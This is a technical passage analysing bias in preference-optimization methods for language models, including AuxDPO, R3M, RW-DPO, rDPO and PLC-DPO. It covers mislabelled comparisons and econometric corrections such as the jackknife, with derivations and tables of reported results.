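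Suppose every pair among three responses to one prompt is compared, and each response has a separate offset in each comparison. For any number $t$, let $y_1$ have offset $t/2$ and $y_2$ have offset $-t/2$ when they are compared with each other. When $y_1$ is compared with $y_3$, let both have offset $-t/2$, and when $y_2$ is compared with $y_3$, let both have offset $t/2$. Each response's two offsets add up to zero, so the constraint holds whatever the gradients are. The margin between $y_1$ and $y_2$ changes by $t$, and the other two margins stay the same. Repeating this for the other pairs would let the offsets explain every label for that prompt. Using one offset per response, as the theorem does, would prevent this.

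### What the penalties do instead

The implementation does not impose the constraint exactly on large models, so neither $\delta = 0$ nor a flat profiled loss describes it fully. Gopalan and colleagues apply a penalty of $\lambda_{\text{null}} = 1$ to each batch separately, keep every offset between −1 and 1, and add a small reward for large offsets. The objective to maximize over a batch $B$ is

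$$\sum_{i \in B}\log\sigma(\Delta_i + \eta_i) \;-\; \lambda_{\text{null}}\,\|G_B\,\delta_B\|^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{amp}}\,\|\delta_B\|^2,$$

where the columns of $G_B$ are the reference gradients of the responses in the batch and $\lambda_{\text{amp}} = 0.01$.

A batch of four comparisons has eight offsets, far fewer than the number of weights, so the penalty mostly pulls the offsets toward zero. For example, suppose all the gradients are orthogonal with squared length $s$. Ignoring the small reward, the best offset for a comparison with a margin of zero solves $\sigma(-\eta) = s\,\eta$. This gives $\eta = 0.40$ when $s = 1$ and 0.005 when $s = 100$, so AuxDPO would behave almost exactly like DPO when the gradients are long.

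The reward for size works against this. Gopalan and colleagues include it to avoid "the trivial solution" of zero offsets, but the exact constraint requires that solution when the gradients are independent. At the chosen settings, the reward outweighs the penalty only when $\|G_B\delta_B\|^2$ is less than 1% of $\|\delta_B\|^2$. The reward does not depend on the true preferences, so when it outweighs the penalty, it pushes the offsets toward the cap instead of toward the values in the theorem.

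The dataset-wide version of the penalty is much weaker for individual comparisons, because it averages over the data before squaring. Changing one offset from 0 to 1 while the others are zero adds $\lambda s/(4n^2)$ to the penalty but improves the average log loss by an amount of order $1/n$. With enough comparisons, the penalty barely restricts each offset unless many of them shift the average in the same direction.

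The cap guarantees that the loss depends on $\theta$ again, but it does not make the estimate correct. Suppose only the cap restrains the offsets. The chosen response's offset goes to 1 and the rejected one's to −1, whichever response the annotator picked, so the margin of the chosen response always rises by 2. If annotators prefer $y_1$ with probability $p$, a flexible policy's margin converges to the solution of

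$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1 + e^{2+\Delta}}{1 + e^{2-\Delta}}.$$

A true preference of 75% is estimated as 65%. A higher cap would bring the estimated margin closer to half its true value. In the three-response example, $\theta$ would converge to 0.22 if the 5, 5 and 50 comparisons came from separate prompts and the null-space penalty were turned off. That is closer to the RLHF solution than DPO's 0.40, but it still puts $y_1$ ahead of $y_2$.

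These figures use the loss from the paper's main text. The implementation section instead multiplies the offsets by $\beta$ along with the log ratios. At $\beta = 0.1$, the cap would then limit the change in any margin to 0.2, and a true preference of 75% would become 73%. The offsets would do little harm, but they could also absorb very little of a reward that the policy cannot express.

### Accuracy, ablations and memory

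Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO and two DPO variants on three models. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss with a fixed target margin, and DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty meant to raise the probability of the chosen response. They trained the models on UltraFeedback for the out-of-domain tests. For the in-domain tests, they trained on 80% of a benchmark and evaluated on the rest. One benchmark was MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. They turned it into preference data by pairing the correct answer with an incorrect one.

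The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct answer to MMLU-Pro questions.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.37% | 25.37% |
| DPO | 27.06% | 46.60% |
| IPO | 31.73% | 47.17% |
| DPOP | 32.64% | 48.25% |
| AuxDPO | 39.26% | 51.95% |

AuxDPO's out-of-domain advantage over DPO is 12.2 points, more than twice its in-domain advantage. The model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback scored below the original model in five of the ten subjects that Gopalan and colleagues list separately, including history (32.55%, down from 38.06%) and law (23.61%, down from 27.25%). AuxDPO improved on the original model in all ten.

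They also measured how often the models scored the chosen response above the rejected one, as a percentage change from the original model. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, out-of-domain training with AuxDPO raised this rate by 32.44% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, 43.27% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama and 18.36% for Qwen3-0.6B, compared with changes of 14.31%, 14.11% and −8.16% for DPO. AuxDPO did best in nearly every comparison on this measure, but IPO did better out of domain on MMLU-Pro with the smaller Llama, with a gain of 14.58% compared with 12.52% for AuxDPO.

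The theorem does not cover the in-domain MMLU-Pro results. The correct answer is always preferred in that data, so the true preference probability is 100%, which no finite reward difference can produce under the Bradley-Terry model. A method can raise accuracy on such data without recovering any reward margin.

In the ablations, Gopalan and colleagues trained only the last 25%, 50% or 75% of the transformer blocks, only the final block, or a small low-rank adapter in the final block, and averaged each result over 20 random seeds. Accuracy usually improved with the number of trainable weights, though the gains shrank beyond 75%. AuxDPO's advantage was large for the final block alone and for the adapter, as one would expect if it compensates for a restricted policy. But even one block of these models has millions of weights, so training it could probably match any margins on the training pairs.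 If so, the advantage would have to come from how the methods generalize to other responses, which the theorem does not describe.

The accuracy also depended on the strength of the null-space penalty. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama trained and tested on MMLU-Pro pairs, the gain was 44.62% at $\lambda = 10$, 45.83% at 1 and 42.21% at 0.1. At 0.01 it fell to 39.27%, slightly below the 39.58% for DPO.

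AuxDPO used about 2.7 times as much total memory as DPO when training the 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. It used 82.4 GiB on six of the GPUs and 55 to 56 GiB on the other two, compared with 29.4 GiB and 22 to 23 GiB for DPO. The 680,000 offsets take up less than 3 MB. The extra memory holds the reference gradients in the penalty, each of which has as many entries as the model has trainable weights.

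### Offsets that training uses only once

The settings for the 8-billion-parameter model include a single training epoch, so training passes over each comparison once. This makes it hard to see how the fitted offsets could affect the policy. When training reaches comparison $i$, the comparison's contribution to the gradient for $\theta$ is

$$-\sigma(-\Delta_i - \eta_i)\,\nabla_\theta \Delta_i.$$

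This expression uses the value $\eta_i$ had before the label influenced it. Training then updates the offset but never uses that comparison again. The penalties provide no other route for the label's influence, because they contain only the offsets and the reference model's fixed gradients.

If the offsets start at zero, a single pass with one update per batch gives $\theta$ the same gradients as DPO at every step. If they start at random values centered on zero, they mainly add noise. At a margin of zero, starting offsets of 1 and −1 give weights of 0.27 and 0.73, which average to the usual 0.5. Gopalan and colleagues say they keep the offsets in a batch from all being zero, for example by normalizing them, but they do not report the starting values.

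Several details could still produce a difference. The implementation might update the offsets more than once per batch, or some experiments might use more than one epoch. If the optimizer limits the combined size of all the gradients, large offset gradients would shrink the steps for $\theta$, much like a lower learning rate. In the exact version for small models, all the offsets are combinations of shared coefficients. Updating those coefficients on early comparisons changes the offsets on later ones, so a single pass is enough for the offsets to matter.

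The effect of $\lambda$ in the 1-billion-parameter experiment supports the same conclusion. With separate offsets and one pass, $\lambda$ has no direct influence on $\theta$, so the differences between settings of $\lambda$ must come from one of these details or from random variation between runs. Repeating the training with every offset frozen at its starting value would be a simple check. If the advantage over DPO remained, estimating the offsets could not be its cause. Training for many epochs would instead test whether estimating the offsets matters, since they would then have time to fit the labels and the limits derived above would begin to apply.

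## Penalized parameters for comparisons that may be mislabelled

AuxDPO's offsets are supposed to represent reward that the policy cannot express, but an offset on a comparison can also represent an annotator's mistake. If most labels are right, most of these offsets should be zero, and a penalty can keep them at zero. Luo and colleagues cite two precedents from statistics. In 2011, Yiyuan She and Art Owen gave every observation in a linear regression its own penalized shift to absorb outliers. In 2014, Julie Tibshirani and Christopher Manning did the same for logistic regression. With one label per comparison, an unpenalized shift could fit any label, so the penalty largely determines what $\theta$ converges to.

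### A shift for each comparison

R3M, the 2024 method of Bukharin and colleagues, adds a shift $\delta_i$ to the margin of each comparison and minimizes

$$\sum_i \big[-\log\sigma(\Delta_i + \delta_i) + \lambda|\delta_i|\big], \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1,$$

where the chosen response's margin $\Delta_i$ can come from a reward model or from DPO's implicit rewards. The absolute-value penalty, also called an $\ell_1$ penalty, has a constant slope and can therefore hold many shifts at exactly zero.

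Raising $\delta_i$ lowers the log loss at the rate $\sigma(-\Delta_i-\delta_i)$ and raises the penalty at the rate $\lambda$. The best shift is the point at which the two rates are equal, or zero if the first rate is already below $\lambda$:

$$\hat\delta_i = \max\{t - \Delta_i,\; 0\}, \qquad t = \log(1/\lambda - 1).$$

A negative shift would make the observed label less likely and add a penalty, so it is never optimal. Training computes $\hat\delta_i$ from the current margin and then takes a gradient step on the model. Unlike AuxDPO's offsets, these shifts affect the policy even if training uses each comparison only once.

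Substituting the best shift gives the profiled loss for one comparison:

$$\ell(\Delta) = \begin{cases}\log(1+e^{-\Delta}) & \text{if } \Delta \geq t,\\[2pt] -\log(1-\lambda) + \lambda(t-\Delta) & \text{if } \Delta < t.\end{cases}$$

Above $t$ this is the ordinary DPO loss, and below $t$ it is a straight line with slope $-\lambda$. The comparison's gradient weight is therefore $\min\{\sigma(-\Delta),\lambda\}$, so R3M is equivalent to DPO with that weight capped at $\lambda$. The cap limits the influence of a wrong label but does not remove it, because a comparison whose label the policy very strongly contradicts still has weight $\lambda$.

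### What the cap does to correct labels

Suppose no label is corrupted, annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ 75% of the time, and $\lambda = 0.2$, so that $t = \log 4 \approx 1.39$. The true margin is 1.10. A flexible policy settles where the pull from the two kinds of label balances. At a margin above $t$, labels for $y_1$ have weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ and labels for $y_2$ have the capped weight of 0.2, so

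$$0.75\,\sigma(-\hat\Delta) = 0.25 \times 0.2.$$

This gives $\sigma(-\hat\Delta) = 1/15$ and $\hat\Delta = \log 14 \approx 2.64$, or an estimated preference of 93%. The 25% of annotators who chose $y_2$ made no mistake, but the method treats their labels partly as errors. More prompts would not correct this. At $\lambda = 0.2$, any preference above 50% is estimated as at least 80%, so a preference of 51% is estimated as 81%.

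The distortion is much smaller when $\lambda$ is above one half. By the same calculation, R3M then fits every preference between $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ correctly. With $\lambda = 0.8$, a 75% preference stays at 75%, and a 90% preference becomes 91%. But the cap then applies only when the policy gives the annotator's choice a probability below 20%, so it protects less against errors.

No single $\lambda$ corrects for random flips either. If 20% of labels are reversed at random, a 75% preference appears as 65% in the data and a 90% preference as 74%. Recovering the original preference requires $\lambda = 0.46$ for the 75% preference and $\lambda = 0.28$ for the 90% one.

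### The guarantee covers the plain estimator

Bukharin and colleagues prove an error bound for a finite set of prompts and responses, with bounded rewards. Let $s$ be the number of corrupted comparisons among $n$, and $D$ the number of prompt-response combinations. With high probability,

$$\|\hat R - R^*\|_{\Sigma}^2 + \frac1n\|\hat\delta-\delta^*\|^2 \;\leq\; C\,\frac{s + D}{n},$$

where the first norm measures the average squared error in the margins over the compared pairs. If $s$ and $D$ grow more slowly than $n$, the error goes to zero. They conclude that R3M can learn the reward consistently and identify the outliers.

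The theorem sets $\lambda = 1/n$ in an objective that averages the log loss but sums the penalties:

$$-\frac1n\sum_i\log\sigma(\Delta_i+\delta_i) + \lambda\sum_i|\delta_i|.$$

Raising a shift now lowers the average loss at the rate $\sigma(-\Delta_i-\delta_i)/n$, which is always less than $1/n$, and raises the penalty at the rate $1/n$. Every estimated shift is therefore zero, whatever the reward. This follows from a bound already in the proof, which limits the gradient for each shift to $1/n$.

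The estimator in the theorem is thus ordinary maximum likelihood with bounded rewards. The bound shows that this estimator tolerates a vanishing share of corrupted labels, but it doesn't show that the shifts help, and it can't show that they identify outliers. The error term for the shifts is small only because the estimated shifts are zero and nearly all the true ones are too.

Scaled to a single comparison, $\lambda = 1/n$ is a penalty of 1, at which the cap never applies. The experiments used penalties from 0.1 to 0.9 on this scale, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem also does not cover a fixed share of wrong labels, because $s/n$ then stays constant as $n$ grows.

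### Results with capped weights

Bukharin and colleagues first tested R3M on three simulated robots. They generated labels from the true reward, then corrupted them to imitate three kinds of annotator: one who chose more randomly when the two rewards were close, one who gave too much weight to recent events, and one who made errors on the clearest pairs. R3M did better than the standard loss in 26 of the 27 settings. With random choices at a moderate noise level, it raised the return from 67% to 85% of what training on the true reward achieved for the Ant robot, and from 41% to 65% for the Hopper robot. In the one exception, 6.25% of the pairs had errors, and R3M reached 90% while the standard loss reached 94%.

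They also trained Llama-2 7B on existing human labels without adding errors. R3M's win rate over the supervised model was 64.1% on dialogue and 62.1% on summarization, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for DPO. Each test had 800 prompts, so the standard error of each win rate is about 1.7 points. Filtering out comparisons with a low learned margin and retraining gave 62.6% on summarization, but took twice as much training.

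The values of $\lambda$ tested in the language experiments ranged from 0.65 to 0.85, where the calculation above predicts little distortion. Only 1.2% of dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of summarization comparisons received a shift. Claude 3, another language model, agreed with the human label less often on comparisons with a positive shift. This suggests that some of these comparisons had doubtful labels, but Claude's disagreement does not prove that the annotators were wrong.

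### Reliability weights

The RW-DPO method of Luo and colleagues, from October 2026, replaces the shift with a reliability weight $w_i$. The probability of the observed label is $w_i\sigma(\Delta_i) + (1-w_i)\sigma(-\Delta_i)$, which they rewrite as

$$\tfrac12 + \big(w_i-\tfrac12\big)m_i, \qquad m_i = \tanh(\Delta_i/2).$$

The agreement $m_i$ runs from −1, when the policy completely contradicts the label, to 1, when it completely agrees. Since the probability is linear in $w_i$, its maximum is at one of the ends. Without a penalty, the best weight is 1 if the policy agrees with the label and 0 if it disagrees, and the profiled loss is

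$$-\sum_i\log\sigma(|\Delta_i|).$$

Exchanging the chosen and rejected responses changes the sign of $\Delta_i$ but not $|\Delta_i|$, so the loss no longer depends on the labels. It falls as a margin grows in either direction, and training would strengthen whatever preferences the policy already had. The penalty and the starting point must therefore make training depend on the labels. RW-DPO starts from a policy trained by ordinary DPO, and its penalty is lower for keeping most labels than for reversing most of them.

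The penalty applies to $u_i = -\log w_i$, which is zero for a fully trusted label. It is the minimax-concave penalty,

$$\varrho(u) = \begin{cases}\lambda u - \dfrac{u^2}{2a} & \text{if } u \leq a\lambda,\\[6pt] \dfrac{a\lambda^2}{2} & \text{if } u > a\lambda,\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ and $a$ are constants unrelated to R3M's penalty. The initial slope $\lambda$ keeps a weight at exactly 1 when the policy disagrees only mildly with the label. The slope then falls, and it reaches zero at the saturation weight $w_{\text{sat}} = e^{-a\lambda}$. Reducing the weight further costs nothing more, so a complete reversal has a finite price. An $\ell_1$ penalty on $u$ would make that price infinite. Luo and colleagues also cite She and Owen's result that an $\ell_1$ penalty loses the consistency that a nonconvex one can achieve in linear regression.

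RW-DPO alternates between the weights and the policy. To update a weight, it replaces the penalty with its tangent at the current weight, whose slope is $s_i = \max\{\lambda + \log(w_i)/a,\,0\}$. The new weight is 1 if $m_i \geq 0$. If $m_i < 0$, it is

$$\min\Big\{1,\; \frac{s_i(1-m_i)}{2|m_i|(1+s_i)}\Big\},$$

which gives 0 once $s_i = 0$. The policy then takes weighted DPO steps in which a weight of one half removes a comparison's influence and a lower weight reverses it.

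Margins grow during training, so more and more comparisons would fall below a fixed threshold. For the weight updates, RW-DPO therefore divides each margin by a robust estimate of the standard deviation of all the margins. It does not subtract the average, so a negative value still means that the policy contradicts the label. The first update reduces a weight only if the standardized margin is below $-c$, where $c$ satisfies $\lambda = e^c - 1$.

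For fine-tuning, Luo and colleagues set $c = 0.85$ and $w_{\text{sat}} = 0.005$. A comparison with a standardized margin of −2 then gets a weight of 0.66 at the first update and settles at 0.64 if the margin does not change. The weight never falls below 0.54, however strong the disagreement, so these settings never reverse a label. With $c = 1$ and $w_{\text{sat}} = 0.3$, the weight would fall to zero for standardized margins below −1.87.

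Even a moderate reduction can remove most of a label's influence. If the unstandardized margin is also −2, the comparison's gradient weight falls from 0.88 under DPO to 0.07 at $w = 0.64$.

As with R3M, this reduction can distort a preference even when every label is correct. Let a share $p > \tfrac12$ of annotators prefer $y_1$, let labels for $y_1$ keep a weight of 1, and hold the weight on labels for $y_2$ at $w$. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives a fitted preference of

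$$\sigma(\hat\Delta) = \frac{p\,w}{2w-1}.$$

With $p = 0.75$ and $w = 0.9$, the result is 84%. At $w = 0.64$, the formula gives a value above 1, so no finite margin minimizes the loss and the policy becomes more confident as long as training continues. Standardizing the margins does not prevent this, because it cancels any growth they all share.

### What one label can reveal

These distortions reflect a limit on any method that tries to find wrong labels from one label per comparison. Luo and colleagues consider an observer who knows the true margin $d$ and thinks that the label is equally likely to be correct or flipped. The best rule is to call the label flipped if it contradicts the margin. The probability of error is

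$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}},$$

or 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. No amount of data on other comparisons lowers it, because the observer already knows the margin.

Classifying every comparison correctly is much harder. With $n$ comparisons of margin $d$, the expected number of mistakes is about $ne^{-d}$, which is small only if $d$ is larger than $\log n$. Luo and colleagues prove that margins slightly above $\log n$ are enough. They also prove that if a fixed share of the margins stays bounded, the chance of classifying every comparison correctly goes to zero for any method. For 20,000 comparisons, $\log n$ is about 9.9, and at that margin annotators would choose the worse response about once in 20,000 comparisons.

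When flips are rarer, the observer needs stronger evidence to call a label flipped. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped, the odds that a label contradicting the margin was flipped are $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}e^{|d|}$ to 1. With 10% of labels flipped, a flip is more likely than not only if $|d|$ exceeds $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, which corresponds to a 90% preference. On closer pairs, such a label is more likely to be a correct record of a minority opinion.

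### When the weights and the policy are consistent

Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO can be consistent even if a fixed share of the labels is flipped. The theorem applies to a model much simpler than a language model, in which each margin is a linear function of a fixed number of features. The true weights are all 0 or 1, and the set of flipped comparisons can depend on the features.

The theorem requires the true margins to grow with the dataset, faster than $\log n$ for typical pairs, so in the limit annotators hardly ever choose the worse response unless the label is flipped. Collecting more prompts of the same kind leaves the distribution of true margins unchanged, so many comparisons always remain below the detection limit.

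The error in the starting policy's direction must also go to zero. Luo and colleagues expect ordinary DPO to satisfy this condition when flips are random and the features are distributed symmetrically. DPO can fail to satisfy it when flips depend on the features, even if they affect only a minority of labels. Suppose annotators chose the longer response whenever the better one was shorter. DPO would learn to favor longer responses, and few labels would contradict that preference, so RW-DPO would not correct the wrong ones.

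Under these conditions and some technical ones, including a cut that shrinks to zero, the angle between the estimated and true parameters and the average error in the weights both go to zero. RW-DPO also flags and reverses nearly all the flipped labels. The theorem holds for any fixed number of passes between weights and policy, but its error bound more than triples with each pass, so it does not show that further passes improve the estimated direction.

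The result covers only the direction of the parameters, as in maximum score estimation. The scale depends on how often annotators choose the worse response on close pairs, and a flipped label on a close pair looks the same as an ordinary disagreement. Luo and colleagues note that such flips bias every estimate of the scale. A further result shows that if all the flips are on clear pairs, the scale can also be recovered, provided that a fit to the correct labels would recover it.

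The main theorems cover none of the settings that Luo and colleagues report. A separate proposition covers $c = 1$ with $w_{\text{sat}} = 0.3$, but not the settings for language models. For those, Luo and colleagues expect at best a bias of the same order as the flip rate.

### One flip rate, or a model of flips

Other methods avoid estimating a parameter for every comparison by making stronger assumptions. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same known probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed. Let $L_i$ be the DPO loss for the observed label and $L_i'$ the loss for its reverse. Their method, rDPO, minimizes the average of

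$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L_i - \varepsilon L_i'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. An earlier method, conservative DPO (cDPO), uses $(1-\varepsilon)L_i + \varepsilon L_i'$ instead. Random flips already move the estimate towards 50%, and cDPO moves it further.

In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) give each comparison a weight between 0 and 1 and fix the sum of the weights at the number of comparisons to keep. They prove that the best weights are all 0 or 1, so the method drops the comparisons with the largest losses. Unlike RW-DPO, ROPO cannot reverse a label. They also modify the loss, because they found that the DPO loss separates wrong labels from correct ones poorly. If 30% of labels are flipped and the true preference probabilities are 60%, their guarantee that a correct label has a lower loss than a wrong one holds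 only if the policy's probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their limit.

The table shows what these approaches do to a true preference of 75%, assuming every pair is alike and the policy can fit any margin. The last row applies the trimming rule to the ordinary DPO loss.

| Method | Estimate with no flips | Estimate with 20% random flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 75% | 65% |
| cDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 65% | 59% |
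| rDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 92% | 75% |
| R3M, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 93% | 89% |
| R3M, $\lambda = 0.8$ | 75% | 65% |
| Drop the 20% of labels with the largest losses | 94% | 81% |

Only rDPO corrects for flipped labels, and only when $\varepsilon$ equals the true flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues show that for policies whose log probabilities are linear in known features, the bound on rDPO's error grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The data it needs therefore grow with the square of that factor, to 2.8 times as much at 20% flips and 25 times as much at 40%. The correction works only on average across labels. A comparison's gradient weight is DPO's weight plus the constant $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so it never falls to zero. A policy flexible enough to fit every label separately would therefore have no finite optimum.

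In a test on film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, rDPO's average reward was 0.99 after 1,000 training steps, the same as DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation.

The flip rate can also vary systematically. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, predict each comparison's flip probability by logistic regression on the responses' lengths, log probabilities and implicit rewards. These features stay the same if the chosen and rejected responses are swapped, so the regression cannot simply discount whichever labels disagree with the policy. Its coefficients are not incidental parameters, because all comparisons share them.

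Xu and colleagues claim consistency if the estimated flip probabilities are accurate, but one label per comparison may not be enough to estimate them accurately. If 74% of labels on a certain kind of pair favor $y_1$, the true preference for $y_1$ could be 74% with no flips or 90% with a flip rate of 20%. Distinguishing between these explanations requires assumptions about how flips and rewards vary between pairs, and those assumptions are hard to check when the policy is very flexible.

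*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) computes the correction by a fixed rule. It standardizes each margin and uses the result to divide the comparison among clean, flipped and tied states. The loss combines the ordinary DPO loss, its reverse and a term that discourages large margins, with more correction when one state clearly dominates. Because standardizing subtracts the average margin, a label that the policy agrees with still counts as partly suspect if the policy supports it less than usual. Cho and colleagues leave theoretical guarantees to future work. In their tests over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO's average win rate over DPO was 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for rDPO, the next-best method.

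### Simulations with known flips

Luo and colleagues compared RW-DPO with several of these approaches in their linear model, where the true parameters are known. They used between 2,000 and 8,000 comparisons and flipped 10% to 40% of them, either at random or mostly among those with a particular feature unrelated to the true preference. The table gives the length of the error in the estimated parameters, divided by the length of the true parameters.

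| Method | Random flips | Feature-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the correct labels | 0.162 | 0.167 |
| DPO | 0.632 | 0.666 |
| rDPO | 0.406 | 0.556 |
| Likelihood with a single flip rate | 0.385 | 0.530 |
| $\ell_1$ shift for each comparison | 0.393 | 0.545 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.394 | 0.536 |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.526 |

RW-DPO had the lowest error of any method without access to the correct labels. But the likelihood with a single flip rate, which sets every $w_i$ to the same value, came within 0.004 of it in both columns, so one shared nuisance parameter gave almost all the improvement over DPO. With random flips, the methods mainly corrected the scale of the parameters. They hardly improved the direction, because random flips made DPO's estimate of it noisier but did not bias it. With feature-dependent flips at a 40% rate, no method recovered the direction.

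The separate weights identified wrong labels better when the flips were confined to clear pairs, those with margins of at least 3.5. In that setting, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones, while the $\ell_1$ shifts flagged 99% and 35%. On data without flips, RW-DPO's error was only slightly higher than DPO's (0.178 compared with 0.162), while the likelihood with a single flip rate had an error of 0.311.

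Every method was tuned on a validation set with correct labels, equal in size to a fifth of the data. Developers usually have no such set, and building one would require many labels per comparison when labels are as uncertain as those in HH-RLHF.

### Fine-tuning with 10–30% flipped labels

In the language-model experiment, Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. They gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate. A reward model compared each policy's responses with those of a DPO policy trained on the unflipped labels. The table gives win rates after two epochs, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the share of unflipped held-out comparisons on which the policy preferred the chosen response.

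| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Accuracy on held-out comparisons at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | 65.3% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% | 66.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 61.2% |

RW-DPO's win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose, and it stayed above that of DPO trained on the unflipped labels. This does not seem to be because RW-DPO recovered the preferences better, since it predicted the held-out labels less accurately than DPO did, and cDPO had the highest accuracy but the lowest win rate.

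The weights also identified few of the flips. RW-DPO reduced the weight of about 30% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the others. Of the labels it down-weighted, 24%, 40% and 50% were flipped at the three flip rates. An observer who knew the true margins would do about as well on pairs with a margin of 1, where 23%, 40% and 54% of the labels that contradict the margin would be flips. On such close pairs, a better algorithm could not identify flips much more accurately from the same labels.

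PLC-DPO's results make it even less likely that detecting flipped labels explains the win rates. Luo and colleagues recomputed its corrections from the final policy and found them spread evenly over flipped and unflipped labels. Yet its average win rate on the flipped datasets was 54.0%, almost the same as RW-DPO's 54.1%. Cho and colleagues report that their method's flip weights do distinguish corrupted pairs, scoring 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two analyses measure different things, since Luo and colleagues counted only the correction that entered the loss.

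Both methods might do well partly because they make the policy more confident. Down-weighting the labels that a policy contradicts enlarges its margins, as in the calculation for a 75% preference, and moves it further from the reference model. This could explain why, after one epoch on unflipped labels, RW-DPO had a win rate of 48.8% and DPO only 37.8%, although there were no injected errors to correct. A second epoch raised DPO's win rate to 50.0%. Training DPO for longer, or with a higher learning rate or a different $\beta$, would test whether it can match RW-DPO on unflipped labels.

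## Panel-data corrections when the parameters cannot be removed

Conditional likelihood removes a prompt constant when the noise is logistic, but not under most other kinds of noise, and it does not remove a prompt temperature or a free offset on one comparison. In these cases econometricians estimate the bias and subtract it, model how the unwanted parameters are distributed, or look for equations for $\theta$ that are only slightly affected by errors in those parameters. They developed these remedies for panels of people and firms, which often have more observations per unit than preference datasets have labels per prompt.

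### Subtracting the bias

*Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models* (Fernández-Val and Weidner, 2018) gives a rule of thumb that the bias is on the order of the number of estimated parameters divided by the number of observations. With one constant per prompt and $K$ labels per prompt, this ratio is about $1/K$. AuxDPO has 680,000 offsets for 340,000 comparisons, so its ratio is 2, far outside the range in which the approximation behind the rule makes sense.

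Jinyong Hahn and Whitney Newey developed the analytical correction for nonlinear panels in 2004. It starts from the expansion $\theta_K = \theta_0 + B/K + O(1/K^2)$. The analyst derives a formula for $B$, fills in the estimated parameters, and subtracts $\hat B/K$ from the original estimate. In Neyman and Scott's variance problem $B = -v$, so the corrected estimate is $\hat v\,(1 + 1/K)$. With two measurements per unit, this raises the limit from half to three quarters of the true variance. Arellano and Hahn show that recalculating $B$ from each corrected estimate would eventually remove all the bias in this example, but they warn that iteration does not generally improve the estimator's large-sample properties.

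The correction is much less reliable for thumbs-up data with $K = 2$. On a prompt with one rating of each kind, the fitted approval probabilities are $\sigma(\hat\Delta/2)$ and $\sigma(-\hat\Delta/2)$. Putting them into Arellano and Hahn's formula gives

$$\hat B = \frac{\tanh(\hat\Delta/4)}{\sigma(\hat\Delta/2)\,\sigma(-\hat\Delta/2)} = 2\sinh(\hat\Delta/2).$$

Prompts with two matching ratings contribute nothing. Since $\hat\Delta$ converges to $2\Delta$, the corrected margin $\hat\Delta - \hat B/2$ converges to $2\Delta - \sinh\Delta$. The correction is accurate for close pairs, and a true preference of 60% stays at 60%. But a preference of 75% becomes 70%, and one of 90% becomes 49%, which makes the better response look slightly worse.

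### The jackknife with few labels

The jackknife estimates the bias by refitting the model on fewer labels per prompt, which avoids the need for a formula. In the split-panel version, from Geert Dhaene and Koen Jochmans (2015), the analyst divides each prompt's labels into two halves, fits the model to each half, and calculates

$$\hat\theta_{\text{split}} = 2\hat\theta_K - \tfrac12\big(\hat\theta^{(1)} + \hat\theta^{(2)}\big).$$

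Each half has $K/2$ labels per prompt, so its leading bias is $2B/K$, twice that of the full estimate. The formula therefore subtracts $2B/K$ from $2B/K$, leaving only smaller bias terms. Hahn and Newey's earlier version leaves out one label per prompt at a time and uses $K\hat\theta_K - (K-1)\bar\theta_{K-1}$, where $\bar\theta_{K-1}$ is the average of the refitted estimates.

The smaller terms are not small at low $K$. Suppose that joint estimation inflates the margins by the approximate factor $K/(K-1)$. The split-panel estimate is then the true margin multiplied by

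$$\frac{2K}{K-1} - \frac{K/2}{K/2-1} = 1 - \frac{2}{(K-1)(K-2)},$$

and the same calculation for the leave-one-out version gives $1 - \frac{1}{(K-1)(K-2)}$.

| Labels per prompt ($K$) | Error with no correction | Error with leave-one-out jackknife | Error with split-panel jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +100% | undefined | undefined |
| 3 | +50% | −50% | undefined |
| 4 | +33% | −17% | −33% |
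| 6 | +20% | −5% | −10% |
| 8 | +14% | −2% | −5% |
| 20 | +5% | −0.3% | −0.6% |

At $K = 4$, the split-panel jackknife replaces an overestimate with an underestimate of the same size. A true preference of 75% would be estimated as 68% with the correction and 81% without it. With two labels, each half has only one, which is not enough to identify the margin.

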